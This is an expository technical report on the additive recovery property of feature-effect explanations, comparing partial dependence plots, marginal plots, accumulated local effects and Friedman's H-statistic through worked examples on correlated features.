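# The additive recovery property of feature-effect methods: which terms of a prediction function an explanation attributes to a feature

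## What the property says

A feature-effect method shows how a machine-learning model's prediction changes with one input or a small set of inputs, usually as a curve and sometimes as a single number. Such a method has the additive recovery property if its output for the chosen input contains only the parts of the model that involve that input. The idea comes from *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, a paper that Daniel Apley posted alone in 2016 and revised with Jingyu Zhu in 2019. It proposes plots for neural networks, large decision trees and other models whose formulas are too complex to read.

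### Prediction functions, effects and averages

Once training is over, a model is a function: it takes the values of several inputs, the features, and returns a number. Take a model that predicts the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, from its floor area in square metres and its distance from the city centre in kilometres:

$$f = 50 + 4\cdot\text{area} - 10\cdot\text{distance} - 0.1\cdot\text{area}\cdot\text{distance}$$

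This $f$ is the prediction function. Prediction functions used in practice rarely have such a short formula, but a computer can evaluate them at any combination of feature values. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) treats $f$ as given and fixed, so only the features are random, and this report does the same.

The term $4\cdot\text{area}$ is a main effect, a term that depends on a single feature. The last term is an interaction between area and distance. An extra square metre adds 4 thousand euros in the centre but only 3 thousand ten kilometres out, and no sum of a function of area and a function of distance can reproduce that difference. Two features are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together in the data, as area and distance do if the large flats are mostly in the suburbs.

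To draw a single curve for area, a method has to do something about distance, and the usual answer is to average over it. Marginal averaging ignores the area of the flat: for 150 square metres, it averages the prediction over the distances of all flats in the data, central ones included. Conditional averaging uses only the distances at which flats of about 150 square metres occur, which are mostly suburban. In symbols, with $x_S$ for the features of interest and $X_{-S}$ for the remaining features, the two averages are

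$$E[f(x_S, X_{-S})] \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[f(x_S, X_{-S}) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The marginal average is also called partial dependence. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also gives a centred version, which subtracts the mean prediction so that the curve averages to zero.

Marginal and conditional averages agree when the features are independent but differ when they are correlated. With correlated features, marginal averaging combines values that rarely or never occur together, such as a very large flat in the centre, so it extrapolates by evaluating the model far from its training data. Conditional averaging stays near the data, but as area increases along the curve, the typical distance from the centre also increases.

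### One function, many sums

The parts of the model in the opening definition are the terms of an additive decomposition. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, write a prediction function as a constant, plus a term for each feature, a term for each pair of features, and so on up to one term in all of them. For two features this gives

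$$f(x_1,x_2) = g_0 + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + g_{12}(x_1,x_2).$$

Every function has such a decomposition. The trouble is that it has many. The product $x_1x_2$ looks like a pure interaction, yet for any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$x_1x_2 = (x_1-a)(x_2-b) + a\,x_2 + b\,x_1 - ab.$$

With $a=b=0$, the formula contains only an interaction. With $a=3$ and $b=0$, the same function is written $(x_1-3)x_2 + 3x_2$, which includes a term in $x_2$ alone. Setting $b=5$ adds a main effect of $x_1$ with slope 5, and setting $b=-5$ adds one with slope $-5$. All these formulas give identical predictions everywhere. Extra constraints on the terms can single out one version, and functional ANOVA, covered in a later section, consists largely of choosing such constraints.

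If $x_1$ is the feature of interest, then $3x_2$ is a foreign term because it depends only on the remaining features. Whether $f$ has a foreign term therefore depends on how one writes $f$. This is awkward because the property is meant to keep foreign terms out of the explanation.

### The definition

Scholbeck and colleagues decompose the prediction function into terms and prove that a finite difference, the change in prediction when one feature moves by a set amount, recovers only the terms that depend on that feature. They later generalized this result into a definition, crediting Apley and Zhu. A technique has additive recovery if it recovers only terms that depend on the features of interest or are interactions between those features and others.

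"Recovers" carries much of the weight in that sentence, and a small case shows why it needs pinning down. Take $f = x_1x_2$ and raise $x_1$ by one unit. The prediction changes by

$$(x_1+1)x_2 - x_1x_2 = x_2.$$

The definition allows this output, even though it is a function of $x_2$ alone, because the criterion is which term the output comes from, and this one comes from the interaction. The output correctly describes how $x_1$ acts, since increasing $x_1$ by one unit adds $x_2$ to the prediction.

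A form that never mentions a decomposition settles the matter. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, treat an effect method as a map that takes a prediction function and a data distribution and returns a curve. They study how far the curve moves when someone perturbs the data or the model. Additive recovery concerns one particular perturbation of the model. Write $T_S(f)$ for the method's output for the features of interest. The method has additive recovery if, for every prediction function $f$ and every function $B$ of the remaining features,

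$$T_S(f + B) = T_S(f) + c,$$

where the number $c$ may depend on $B$ and on the data but not on $x_S$. In words, adding anything that involves only the remaining features can slide the curve up or down but cannot change its shape.

The property allows for a constant because many methods report the level of the prediction rather than changes in it. If every flat in a city cost 20 thousand euros more, a curve of average price against area would move up by that amount, but this would not be a new effect of area. If the curve is centred, the allowance is no longer needed, and the condition becomes that $B$ does not change the curve at all.

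This version covers every decomposition of $f$, because the terms that don't involve the feature of interest always add up to some function $B$ of the remaining features, and the condition guarantees that deleting $B$ doesn't change the shape of the output. An analyst therefore doesn't need to decide whether $x_1x_2$ contains a $3x_2$ term.

It also says something about what a method with the property can use. Pick a reference value $r$ for the features of interest and choose $B(x_{-S}) = -f(r, x_{-S})$, which is a legitimate function of the remaining features. Then

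$$f + B = f(x_S, x_{-S}) - f(r, x_{-S}),$$

which is the change in prediction when the features of interest move from $r$ to $x_S$ and everything else stays put. The method must return the same curve for this function of changes as for $f$ itself, up to a constant. So a method with additive recovery can draw on the model only through such changes. The converse holds too, because $B$ cancels from every change of this kind, and that cancellation is also the whole proof for finite differences.

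### The flat-curve test

For many methods the condition shrinks to something an analyst can check in a minute. Call a method linear if its output for a sum of two functions is the sum of its outputs, and its output for a multiple of a function is the same multiple of the output. Averaging, differencing, differentiating and integrating are all linear, and so is any chain of them. For a linear method

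$$T_S(f+B) = T_S(f) + T_S(B),$$

so additive recovery holds exactly when $T_S(B)$ is constant for every $B$. The test is to feed the method a function that does not contain the feature of interest and see whether the curve is flat. With the flats, this means handing the method a "model" that prices by distance alone, keeping the real data, and asking for the effect of area. One sloping curve is enough to fail a method. To pass one, somebody has to show that the curve is flat for all $B$, which takes an argument and not a plot.

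The choice of data matters as much as the choice of $B$. Marginal and conditional averaging give the same curves when features are independent, so a test on independent features cannot distinguish the two methods. Additive recovery in the full sense must also hold when features are correlated.

If a method is not linear, returning a flat curve for functions that do not involve $x_1$ does not show that it has the property. Suppose a method computes the change in prediction as $x_1$ moves away from zero, then divides by the standard deviation of all predictions to make different models comparable. For a function of $x_2$ alone, it returns zero divided by a positive number, which is a flat curve. Now let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent with standard deviation 1. For $f = x_1$, the method returns a line of slope 1. Adding $B = \sqrt{3}\,x_2$ raises the variance of the predictions from 1 to $1+3=4$,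 which doubles the standard deviation and reduces the slope to one half. The added term does not involve $x_1$ but changes the curve for $x_1$, so the method lacks the property.

Zhu and Apley list the properties that an importance score, a single number for how much a feature matters, ought to satisfy. They list additive recovery separately from the requirement that a feature which appears nowhere in $f$ should score zero, which is the flat-curve test applied to scores. Keeping the two separate makes sense because scores usually involve variances, which are not linear in $f$.

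### Exact recovery

Additive recovery requires a method to keep certain terms out of its output, but it doesn't require the output to contain anything. A method that returns zero for every model and every feature therefore has the property, since adding $B$ to $f$ leaves the output at zero. A method that draws every curve at half its proper height may also have it.

Exact recovery is the demand that the answer also be right, in the case where there is a right answer to compare it with. Suppose that the feature $x_j$ enters $f$ additively,

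$$f(x) = f_j(x_j) + f_{-j}(x_{-j}),$$

where the second term may be as complicated as it likes so long as $x_j$ is not in it. Exact recovery requires $T_j(f) = f_j$ up to a constant. The method that always returns zero fails this as soon as $f_j$ is not flat.

In this case the main effect is determined up to an additive constant, unlike for $x_1x_2$. If two decompositions $f_j + g$ and $f_j^* + g^*$ both give $f$, then $f_j - f_j^* = g^* - g$. The left side can vary only with $x_j$ and the right side only with the other features, so both sides are constant.

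For a linear method, exact recovery is strictly stronger than additive recovery. Setting $f_j = 0$ turns exact recovery into the flat-curve test, which is all that additive recovery requires of a linear method. Apley and Zhu first state their result for functions in which every feature enters additively, $f = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, and that version covers only functions $B$ that are themselves sums of one-feature terms. Extending the result to all $B$ requires the broader statement in their slides on the same work. There, the main effect of a feature is recoverable as long as no interaction involves that feature, even if other features interact with each other.

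Exact recovery of the main effect of $x_j$ does not apply once $x_j$ takes part in an interaction, because there is no longer one true curve. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compared four ways of summarising a model as a sum of one-feature curves and found that they handle its non-additive parts differently. For $x_1x_2$ with correlated features, Apley and Zhu doubt that main effects mean much at all. Additive recovery still applies in such cases. For example, adding $x_2^2$ to $f = x_1x_2$ should not change the shape of the curve a method draws for $x_1$.

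### How the term changed

Partly for historical reasons, much of the literature uses "additive recovery" for what the last few paragraphs call exact recovery, so readers have to check which property a writer means.

Apley called the property "additive unbiasedness" in a 2016 preprint. The August 2019 revision, with Zhu as co-author, has nearly the same passage but uses the name "additive recovery". Apley and Zhu (2020) published the work under the same title in the Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, and the slides, which cite that article, also use the term "additive recovery property". The newer term is better because statisticians call an estimator unbiased if it is right on average over repeated samples, whereas this property holds or fails for a fixed $f$, without repeated sampling.

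Under both names, the property describes a method's output. If $f$ is a sum of one-feature terms, accumulated local effects, the plotting method the paper introduces, recover each term up to a constant. For interactions, if $f$ contains no interaction of more than $k$ features, the method's output for a set of $k$ features is the correct $k$-feature term, plus possibly functions of fewer features from the same set. These extra functions are not foreign terms, because they involve only the features under study.

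Scholbeck and colleagues kept the name but dropped the requirement that the output equal the true term, and their version covers functions with any interactions. In 2025, Zhu and Apley applied the name to importance scores, with a meaning between the two. If $x_j$ enters additively, its score should depend only on $f_j$, for instance by being the variance of $f_j(X_j)$. Like the original claim, this covers only additive features, but it leaves open how the score depends on $f_j$. In this report, "additive recovery" means that a feature's explanation contains no terms that do not involve the feature, and "exact recovery" means that it returns the true main effect.

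### Why a reader of an effect curve needs it

People use effect curves to make decisions about models. Apley and Zhu give the example of a medical model in which the risk of a cardiac event appears to fall as patients get older. They conclude that either the model is unreliable or somebody has discovered something surprising. That inference is sound only if the curve describes the model. If the curve can also include other features' terms, the model's age effect may be sensible, and the apparent fall may come from another feature that varies with age.

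Their other example is a lender that must show a regulator that its credit model does not penalise applicants for their age. Suppose that the model uses income but not age, and that older applicants in the data earn more. A method that attributes terms not involving age to age can draw a sloping curve for it, even though changing the age on an application would not change the score. The opposite mistake, hiding a real penalty on age, is worse. The contribution of rising income may offset the penalty, so that the curve is flat and the model appears not to penalise age. *RHALE*, a 2023 paper on a refinement of accumulated local effects, attributes this kind of fault to plots that average conditionally, which it describes as assigning the combined effect of several features to one.

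Additive recovery is useful for learning how the function's output depends on a feature when the other inputs stay fixed. If the regulator instead wants to know how the scores of older and younger applicants differ in practice, income is part of the answer, and a curve that leaves it out is the wrong one to use.

The property also does not make the prediction function an accurate description of the world. Zhu and Apley borrow an example about scurvy from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. In a regression of scurvy on citrus consumption, citrus would appear to prevent the disease, yet boiled citrus juice did not help sailors, because boiling degrades the vitamin C that prevents scurvy. A perfect effect curve for citrus would have matched the regression and still misled the ship's doctor.

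### The running example

The following sections try the methods on one small function,

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2^2,$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ each follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation 0.9. Apley and Zhu use the same function with different data, 200 points scattered closely around a segment of the line $x_2 = x_1$. The normal version has the advantage that pen and paper are enough for the averages.

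The function has no interaction, so both main effects are unambiguous. For $x_1$, the correct curve is a straight line of slope 1, and the foreign term is $x_2^2$. For $x_2$, the correct curve is the parabola $x_2^2$, and the foreign term is $x_1$. Since $X_2^2$ has mean 1, the centred versions are $x_1$ and $x_2^2 - 1$, and the mean prediction is 1. Contamination is easy to spot because a bend in the curve for $x_1$ can only come from $x_2$, and a tilt in the curve for $x_2$ can only come from $x_1$.

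Because the features are correlated, the distribution of $X_2$ depends on the value of $X_1$. Given $X_1 = x_1$, $X_2$ is normal with mean $0.9\,x_1$ and variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, a standard deviation of about 0.44. At $x_1 = 2$, marginal averaging still draws $x_2$ from the full range around 0, while conditional averaging draws it from a narrow band around 1.8. The point $(2,-1)$ is more than six of these conditional standard deviations from the centre of that band, so a data set of ordinary size would contain no points near it. Evaluating $f$ there is harmless when $f$ is the exact formula above, which is correct everywhere, but a model that had learned the formula from data would have to extrapolate.

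## Marginal plots and partial dependence

The most direct way to get an effect curve is to average the model's predictions at each value of the feature of interest. Two common plots do this and differ only in the distribution they average over. A marginal plot, or M plot, uses conditional averaging, and a partial dependence (PD) plot uses marginal averaging. If $X_1$ is the feature of interest and $X_2$ stands for all the remaining features, the curves are

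$$f_M(x_1) = E[f(X_1,X_2)\mid X_1=x_1] \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_{PD}(x_1) = E[f(x_1,X_2)].$$

The name "marginal plot" is unfortunate because marginal plots, unlike PD plots, do not use the marginal distribution of $X_2$. According to Apley and Zhu, the name comes from ignoring $X_2$, which amounts to working with the joint distribution of the outcome and $X_1$ alone. They also warn that some software, such as the R package gbm, labels PD plots as marginal plots.

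To estimate the PD curve at $x_1$ from $n$ rows of data, an analyst overwrites the first feature with $x_1$ in every row, leaves the other columns alone and averages the $n$ predictions:

$$\hat f_{PD}(x_1) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_1, x_{i,2}).$$

A simple estimate of the M curve uses only the $n(x_1)$ rows whose own value of the first feature lies in a small neighbourhood $N(x_1)$:

$$\hat f_M(x_1) = \frac{1}{n(x_1)}\sum_{i\in N(x_1)} f(x_1, x_{i,2}).$$

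### The flat-curve test

Both methods take averages and are therefore linear, so they have additive recovery exactly when they pass the flat-curve test. For a function $B$ of the remaining features, PD gives $E[B(X_2)]$, which does not depend on $x_1$. The M plot gives $E[B(X_2)\mid X_1=x_1]$, which can change with $x_1$ whenever the features are dependent.

PD therefore has additive recovery. It also has exact recovery, because $f = f_1(x_1) + B(x_2)$ implies $f_{PD}(x_1) = f_1(x_1) + E[B(X_2)]$, regardless of how the features depend on each other.

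The M plot passes for every $B$ only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. Let $B$ equal 1 when $X_2$ lies in some region and 0 elsewhere. The M curve is then the probability of that region given $x_1$, and it is flat for every region only if the distribution of $X_2$ does not depend on $x_1$. Zero correlation is not enough. Suppose that $X_1$ is standard normal and $X_2$ equals $X_1$ or $-X_1$, depending on a fair coin toss. The features are uncorrelated, but $X_2^2 = X_1^2$, so for the model $f = x_2^2$ the M plot of $x_1$ is the parabola $x_1^2$.

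The difference also shows when one compares two points on a curve. For PD,

$$f_{PD}(x_1) - f_{PD}(r) = E[f(x_1,X_2) - f(r,X_2)],$$

which is an average of changes in prediction with everything else held fixed, the only kind of information that a method with additive recovery can use. Two points on an M curve average over different populations, so $X_2$ does not cancel.

In the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2^2$ with standard normal features and correlation 0.9, PD gives $x_1 + E[X_2^2] = x_1 + 1$, or $x_1$ after centring. The M plot uses the mean of $X_2^2$ given $x_1$, which is the conditional variance plus the squared conditional mean, $0.19 + 0.81\,x_1^2$. The centred M curve is therefore $x_1 + 0.81(x_1^2 - 1)$.

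| $x_1$ | Centred PD (the true main effect) | Centred M plot |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0.43 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.43 |

The M curve for $x_1$ falls between $x_1=-2$ and about $-0.62$, although raising $x_1$ always raises the prediction. For $x_2$, the centred M curve is $x_2^2 - 1 + 0.9\,x_2$, whose minimum is at $-0.45$ instead of 0. As the correlation approaches 1, both M curves approach the shape $x + x^2$, and an analyst could no longer tell from them which feature has the linear effect and which the quadratic one.

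### Omitted variable bias

A linear model shows where the extra terms come from. Take $f = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where both features have standard deviation 1, their correlation is $\rho$, and the mean of $X_2$ given $x_1$ is $\rho x_1$. The PD curve has slope $b_1$, while the M curve has slope

$$b_1 + \rho\, b_2.$$

Statisticians call the term $\rho b_2$ omitted variable bias. When a regression of an outcome on $X_1$ leaves out a correlated $X_2$ that also matters, the coefficient of $X_1$ reflects the effects of both. The model behind an M plot contains $X_2$, but the M plot's averaging has the same result as leaving it out. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $b_2 = 1$, a feature with coefficient 0 gets a slope of 0.9, and a feature with coefficient $-0.9$ gets a flat curve. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper on attacks against PD plots, warns that an M plot mixes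 the effects of correlated features even when the plotted feature has no predictive power.

For a general smooth $f$, let $p(x_2\mid x_1)$ be the conditional density of $X_2$. Differentiating the M curve gives two parts:

$$f_M'(x_1) = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\,dx_2 + \int f(x_1,x_2)\,\frac{\partial p(x_2\mid x_1)}{\partial x_1}\,dx_2.$$

The first integral is the average slope of the model in $x_1$. The second measures how the mean prediction changes because the distribution of $X_2$ shifts, and every foreign term enters through it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes the consequence for regression that omitting a variable can change the estimated effect of $X$ even if that variable does not modify the effect. This problem disappears if the two variables are independent.

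Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, rewrite the second integral for the case where $X_2 = m(X_1)$ plus independent noise. It becomes the average of $\partial f/\partial x_2$ times $m'(x_1)$, the rate at which $X_2$ typically changes with $X_1$. In the running example, this is the conditional mean of $2X_2$ times 0.9, or $1.62\,x_1$. Adding the model's own slope of 1 gives the slope of the M curve, $1 + 1.62\,x_1$. Accumulating only the first integral gives accumulated local effects, which the next section covers.

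Interactions add to the gap between the two plots. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, works through the model

$$f = 200 + x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_1x_2,$$

where the features are normal with means 10 and 50 and standard deviations 2 and 5. The PD curve of $x_2$ is $210 + 0.5\,x_2$ at every correlation. The M curve is $228 + 1.94\,x_2 - 0.036\,x_2^2$ at correlation $-0.9$ and $192 - 0.94\,x_2 + 0.036\,x_2^2$ at correlation 0.9. At the average value $x_2=50$, the M slopes are thus $-1.66$ and $2.66$, against 0.5 for PD. Of the gap of 2.16 at correlation 0.9, the foreign term $x_1$ accounts for only 0.36. The remaining 1.8 comes from the interaction, and additive recovery does not forbid a method to include that.

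### When an M plot is the right curve

An M plot suits someone who wants to know what the model predicts for cases with a given feature value. Suppose that, in the earlier price model for flats, flats of 50 square metres lie on average 3 kilometres from the centre, flats of 150 square metres 8 kilometres, and all flats together 5 kilometres. The M curve rises from 205 to 450 thousand euros between the two sizes, and a buyer comparing typical flats of these sizes should expect that difference of 245 thousand. An owner considering an extension needs the PD curve, which rises from 175 to 525 thousand because enlarging a flat by 100 square metres without moving it adds 350 thousand on average.

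Liu and colleagues show that if the prediction function equals the expected outcome given all features, the M curve equals $E[Y\mid X_1=x_1]$, the expected outcome given that one feature. An analyst can therefore check the M curve against average outcomes in the data. A PD curve cannot be checked this way when the features are dependent, because it describes a population in which they are independent.

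Grömping knew of no scientific recommendation for M plots in 2020 and included them only as an example of an unsuitable tool. One has since appeared in *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023), which trains a neural network to estimate conditional averages and applies it to insurance data. The paper treats PD's failure to account for dependence as a deficiency and offers the M curve, under another name, as the correction. For the most important variable, a driver's bonus-malus level (a rating based on past claims), the two curves looked fairly similar.

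Suppressor variables are a harder case. These features are unrelated to the outcome but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise, $x_2$ measures only the noise, and the model computes $f = x_1 - x_2$ to recover the signal. The PD curve of $x_2$ has slope $-1$. The M curve is flat because when $x_2$ increases, $x_1$ increases by the same amount on average. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same flat M curve for an optimal classifier.

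For an analyst looking for features associated with the outcome, the flat curve is correct and the PD curve is misleading. But the flat curve is wrong as a description of the model, because the model subtracts $x_2$. Its flatness also depends entirely on the foreign term $x_1$. If one deletes that term from $f$, the M curve of $x_2$ has a slope of $-1$.

### Friedman's argument for partial dependence

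PD plots come from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, a paper mainly about gradient boosting, which builds a model as a sum of many small decision trees. Friedman starts from the curve one gets by fixing the remaining features at particular values and varying only the features of interest. In general its shape depends on the values chosen. If the features of interest enter $f$ additively, however, those values only move the curve up or down. Every such curve then has the same shape, so the average has it too, and PD gives "a complete description" of how $f$ varies with these features. (He makes a similar point about products, which the next section takes up.)

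Friedman also considered conditional averaging and rejected it. He wrote that it reflects, in addition to the real dependence, "apparent dependencies induced solely by the associations" between the features. For an additive $f$, it would return the right term only if the features of interest were independent of the rest. He had therefore stated the results for both PD and M plots fifteen years before Apley named the property in a preprint.

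Friedman's two data sets show when the result applies. The first came from 9,409 questionnaires filled in by shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the task was to predict income from 13 other answers. A model made of trees with a single split each, which is a sum of one-feature terms, had a relative error of 0.60. Trees with 21 leaves reduced this only to 0.59, so Friedman could keep the additive model, whose PD plots show each feature's contribution completely. The second data set held chemical measurements of 13,317 garnets. There the larger trees cut the error in predicting titanium content from 0.58 to 0.46, and single-feature curves could not fully describe the model. A joint PD plot of gallium and zirconium showed that the prediction hardly depended on either element when the other was at its lowest.

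When two features interact, the PD curve for one includes the interaction averaged over the other. For $f = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_{12}x_1x_2$, Liu and colleagues give the slope of the PD curve for $x_1$ as $b_1 + b_{12}\mu_2$, where $\mu_2$ is the mean of $X_2$. This corresponds to one of the many decompositions of $x_1x_2$, the one with $a=\mu_1$ and $b=\mu_2$ in the formula from the previous section. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) proves more generally that, under a suitable constraint on the decomposition, the PD function of a set of features is the constant plus all terms that involve only features from that set.

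The same paper uses this result to remove protected attributes such as gender from a model. Averaging the prediction function over the marginal distribution of gender deletes every term that contains gender. Refitting the model without gender would instead let features correlated with gender absorb part of its effect through omitted variable bias.

### Exactness in a finite sample

So far the argument has used true averages, but additive recovery also holds exactly for the PD estimate, with any number of rows. Adding $B$ to the model changes the estimate at $x_1$ by

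$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(x_{i,2}).$$

This sum runs over the same rows at every grid point, so it is constant along the curve. In the running example with 200 rows, the average of $x_{i,2}^2$ varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.1, which shifts the line up or down but leaves its slope at exactly 1.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* by breaking down the error in PD estimates. One component, the estimation variance, comes from using a finite sample to compute the average. For a centred curve, this variance depends only on interactions that involve the feature of interest and is zero without them. Averaging over more data does not remove the errors of the fitted model itself.

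The M estimate has no such guarantee, even when the features are independent. It uses different rows at different points, so the average of $B$ fluctuates along the curve. With 20 rows in each neighbourhood, the term $x_2^2$ adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 at each point.

Shortcuts can also make PD inexact. Friedman suggests using a subsample of the rows when the calculation takes too long. PD stays exact if every grid point uses the same subsample. If a program instead draws 100 new rows for each grid point, the foreign term in the running example adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 to a curve that should be a straight line.

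His faster calculation for decision trees is riskier. It sends the value $x_1$ down the tree, following the matching branch at splits on $x_1$ and both branches at splits on other features. It weights those two branches by the shares of training rows that went each way at that split. These shares depend on earlier splits on $x_1$, so the averaging becomes partly conditional.

Suppose a tree represents the additive function that counts how many of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive. It splits on $x_1$ at zero first, then on $x_2$ at zero in both branches. The true effect of $x_1$ is a step of height 1, and the ordinary PD estimate recovers it exactly. But when the features have correlation 0.9, about 86% of the rows with positive $x_1$ also have positive $x_2$, compared with 14% of the other rows. The shortcut therefore gives 1.86 on the right and 0.14 on the left, a step of 1.71 when computed from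 unrounded values.

### Detecting interactions with the H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, turned the behaviour of PD on additive functions into a measure of interaction. If features $j$ and $k$ do not interact, $f$ is the sum of a function without $x_j$ and a function without $x_k$. After centring, the joint PD function of the pair then equals the sum of the two single ones, $F_{jk} = F_j + F_k$. The H-statistic measures how far this equation fails over the rows of the data:

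$$H^2_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \left[\hat F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - \hat F_j(x_{ij}) - \hat F_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i \hat F_{jk}^2(x_{ij},x_{ik})}.$$

In the running example, $x_1 + x_2^2$ has no interaction, and $H^2$ is correctly 0. Adding $x_1x_2$ to the function raises $H^2$ to about 0.22. The calculation would not work with M plots, because replacing the PD functions with conditional averages gives 0.71 instead of 0 for the original function.

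A companion statistic compares $f$ with the sum of $F_j$ and the PD function of all features except $j$, so it detects whether $x_j$ interacts with any other feature. Friedman and Popescu recommend computing it first, then using the pairwise version to find which features $x_j$ interacts with. A third version tests whether three features interact jointly or only in pairs.

Sources disagree about the range of $H^2$. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) says it is standardised between 0 and 1, while *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that it can exceed 1. The upper bound of 1 holds for true averages when the features are independent, but it can fail badly when they are dependent. For $f = (x_1-x_2)^2$ with standard normal features, $H^2$ is 0.5 if the features are independent and about 90 if their correlation is 0.9. At that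 correlation, the two features are nearly equal in the data, so $f$ barely varies, while the single-feature PD functions vary as much as before.

A small denominator can also inflate the statistic when neither feature matters much. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) applied the statistic to a boosted-tree model of a standard benchmark with one true interaction, between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Two pairs of features that do not appear in the true function had the highest values. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) found several spurious interactions in a similar test and preferred a version without the denominator. Friedman and Popescu had anticipated this problem and suggested dividing by the variation of the whole model when only influential interactions are of interest.

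Changing the denominator of the H-statistic does not help if the fitted model contains the interaction. When two features are strongly correlated, a model can represent a curved effect of one of them with that feature alone or with an interaction between the two, and the predictions on the data are almost the same. If the model uses the interaction, the H-statistic correctly detects it, even though the real relationship has no such interaction.

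Friedman and Popescu test whether a value of $H$ is larger than chance would produce. They fit an additive model, add its shuffled errors to its predictions to create artificial outcomes, refit the full model to these outcomes and recompute $H$. Repeating this many times shows which values arise without any true interaction. The procedure works for any type of model, provided one can also fit an additive version, although the survival-analysis paper says that no model-agnostic test exists. Its drawback is the computation needed to refit the full model each time.

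Like PD, the statistic also requires extrapolation. In the 2021 test, even the version without the denominator showed a moderate interaction between $x_4$ and $x_5$ for a random forest trained on correlated features, although the true function contains no such interaction. The paper attributes this result to bias in the PD curves.

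## Accumulated local effects

The slope of an M curve combines the model's average slope in the feature of interest with a second part that contains the contributions of all foreign terms. Apley and Zhu's accumulated local effects (ALE) plot keeps the first part and drops the second. It still averages conditionally, so it stays close to the data, which matters when a fitted model is unreliable away from its data, as in the tree and neural-network experiments of the next section.

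For a smooth prediction function, the ALE curve of $x_1$ takes four steps:

1. Differentiate $f$ with respect to $x_1$. The result, the local effect, is the rate at which the prediction changes with $x_1$ while everything else stays put.
2. At each value $z$, average the local effect over the remaining features as they occur when $X_1 = z$.
3. Integrate these averages from the lowest value of $x_1$ in the data up to the point of interest.
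4. Subtract a constant so that the curve has mean zero.

In symbols,

$$f_{ALE}(x_1) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x_1} E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(X_1,X_2)\;\Big|\;X_1=z\right]dz - c.$$

In the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2^2$, the local effect of $x_1$ is 1 everywhere, so its average is also 1, and integrating and centring that average gives $x_1$. The local effect of $x_2$ is $2x_2$, and the same steps give $x_2^2 - 1$. Both curves are correct whatever the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

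Decision trees need a more general definition, because their predictions are flat except for jumps at the splits. Apley and Zhu cut the range of $x_1$ into intervals. For each interval, they take the cases inside it and average the change in prediction as $x_1$ moves from the left end to the right end. They add up these averages and let the intervals shrink. For a function with finitely many jumps in $x_1$, they prove under mild conditions that the limit is the integral of the average slope plus the sum of the average jumps. The tree from the previous section that counts positive features thus gets a step of height exactly 1, whereas Friedman's shortcut for partial dependence gave 1.71.

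The textbook chapter *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* uses other names: ALE curves are accumulated local profiles there, and M curves are local-dependence profiles.

### A calculation by hand

In practice the intervals stay fixed. Let $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$ be the edges of $K$ bins, and let $N_k$ be the set of $n_k$ rows whose first feature lies in bin $k$. Before centring, the estimate at the edge $z_m$ is

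$$\hat g(z_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in N_k}\left[f(z_k, x_{i,2}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,2})\right].$$

Apley and Zhu place the bin edges at quantiles, so each bin holds about the same number of rows. The following six rows, with edges at $-1$, 0, 1 and 2, show what happens to $x_2^2$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bin | $f$ at right edge | $f$ at left edge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 1 |
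| −0.3 | −0.5 | −1 to 0 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | −1 + 0.25 = −0.75 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 |

Each row keeps its own $x_2$ in both predictions, so $x_2^2$ cancels in every difference. The bin averages are all 1, and the running totals at the four edges are 0, 1, 2 and 3. To centre the curve, the estimator assigns each row the total at the right edge of its bin and subtracts the mean of these values, 2, from each running total. The result is $-2$, $-1$, 0 and 1, a line of slope 1.

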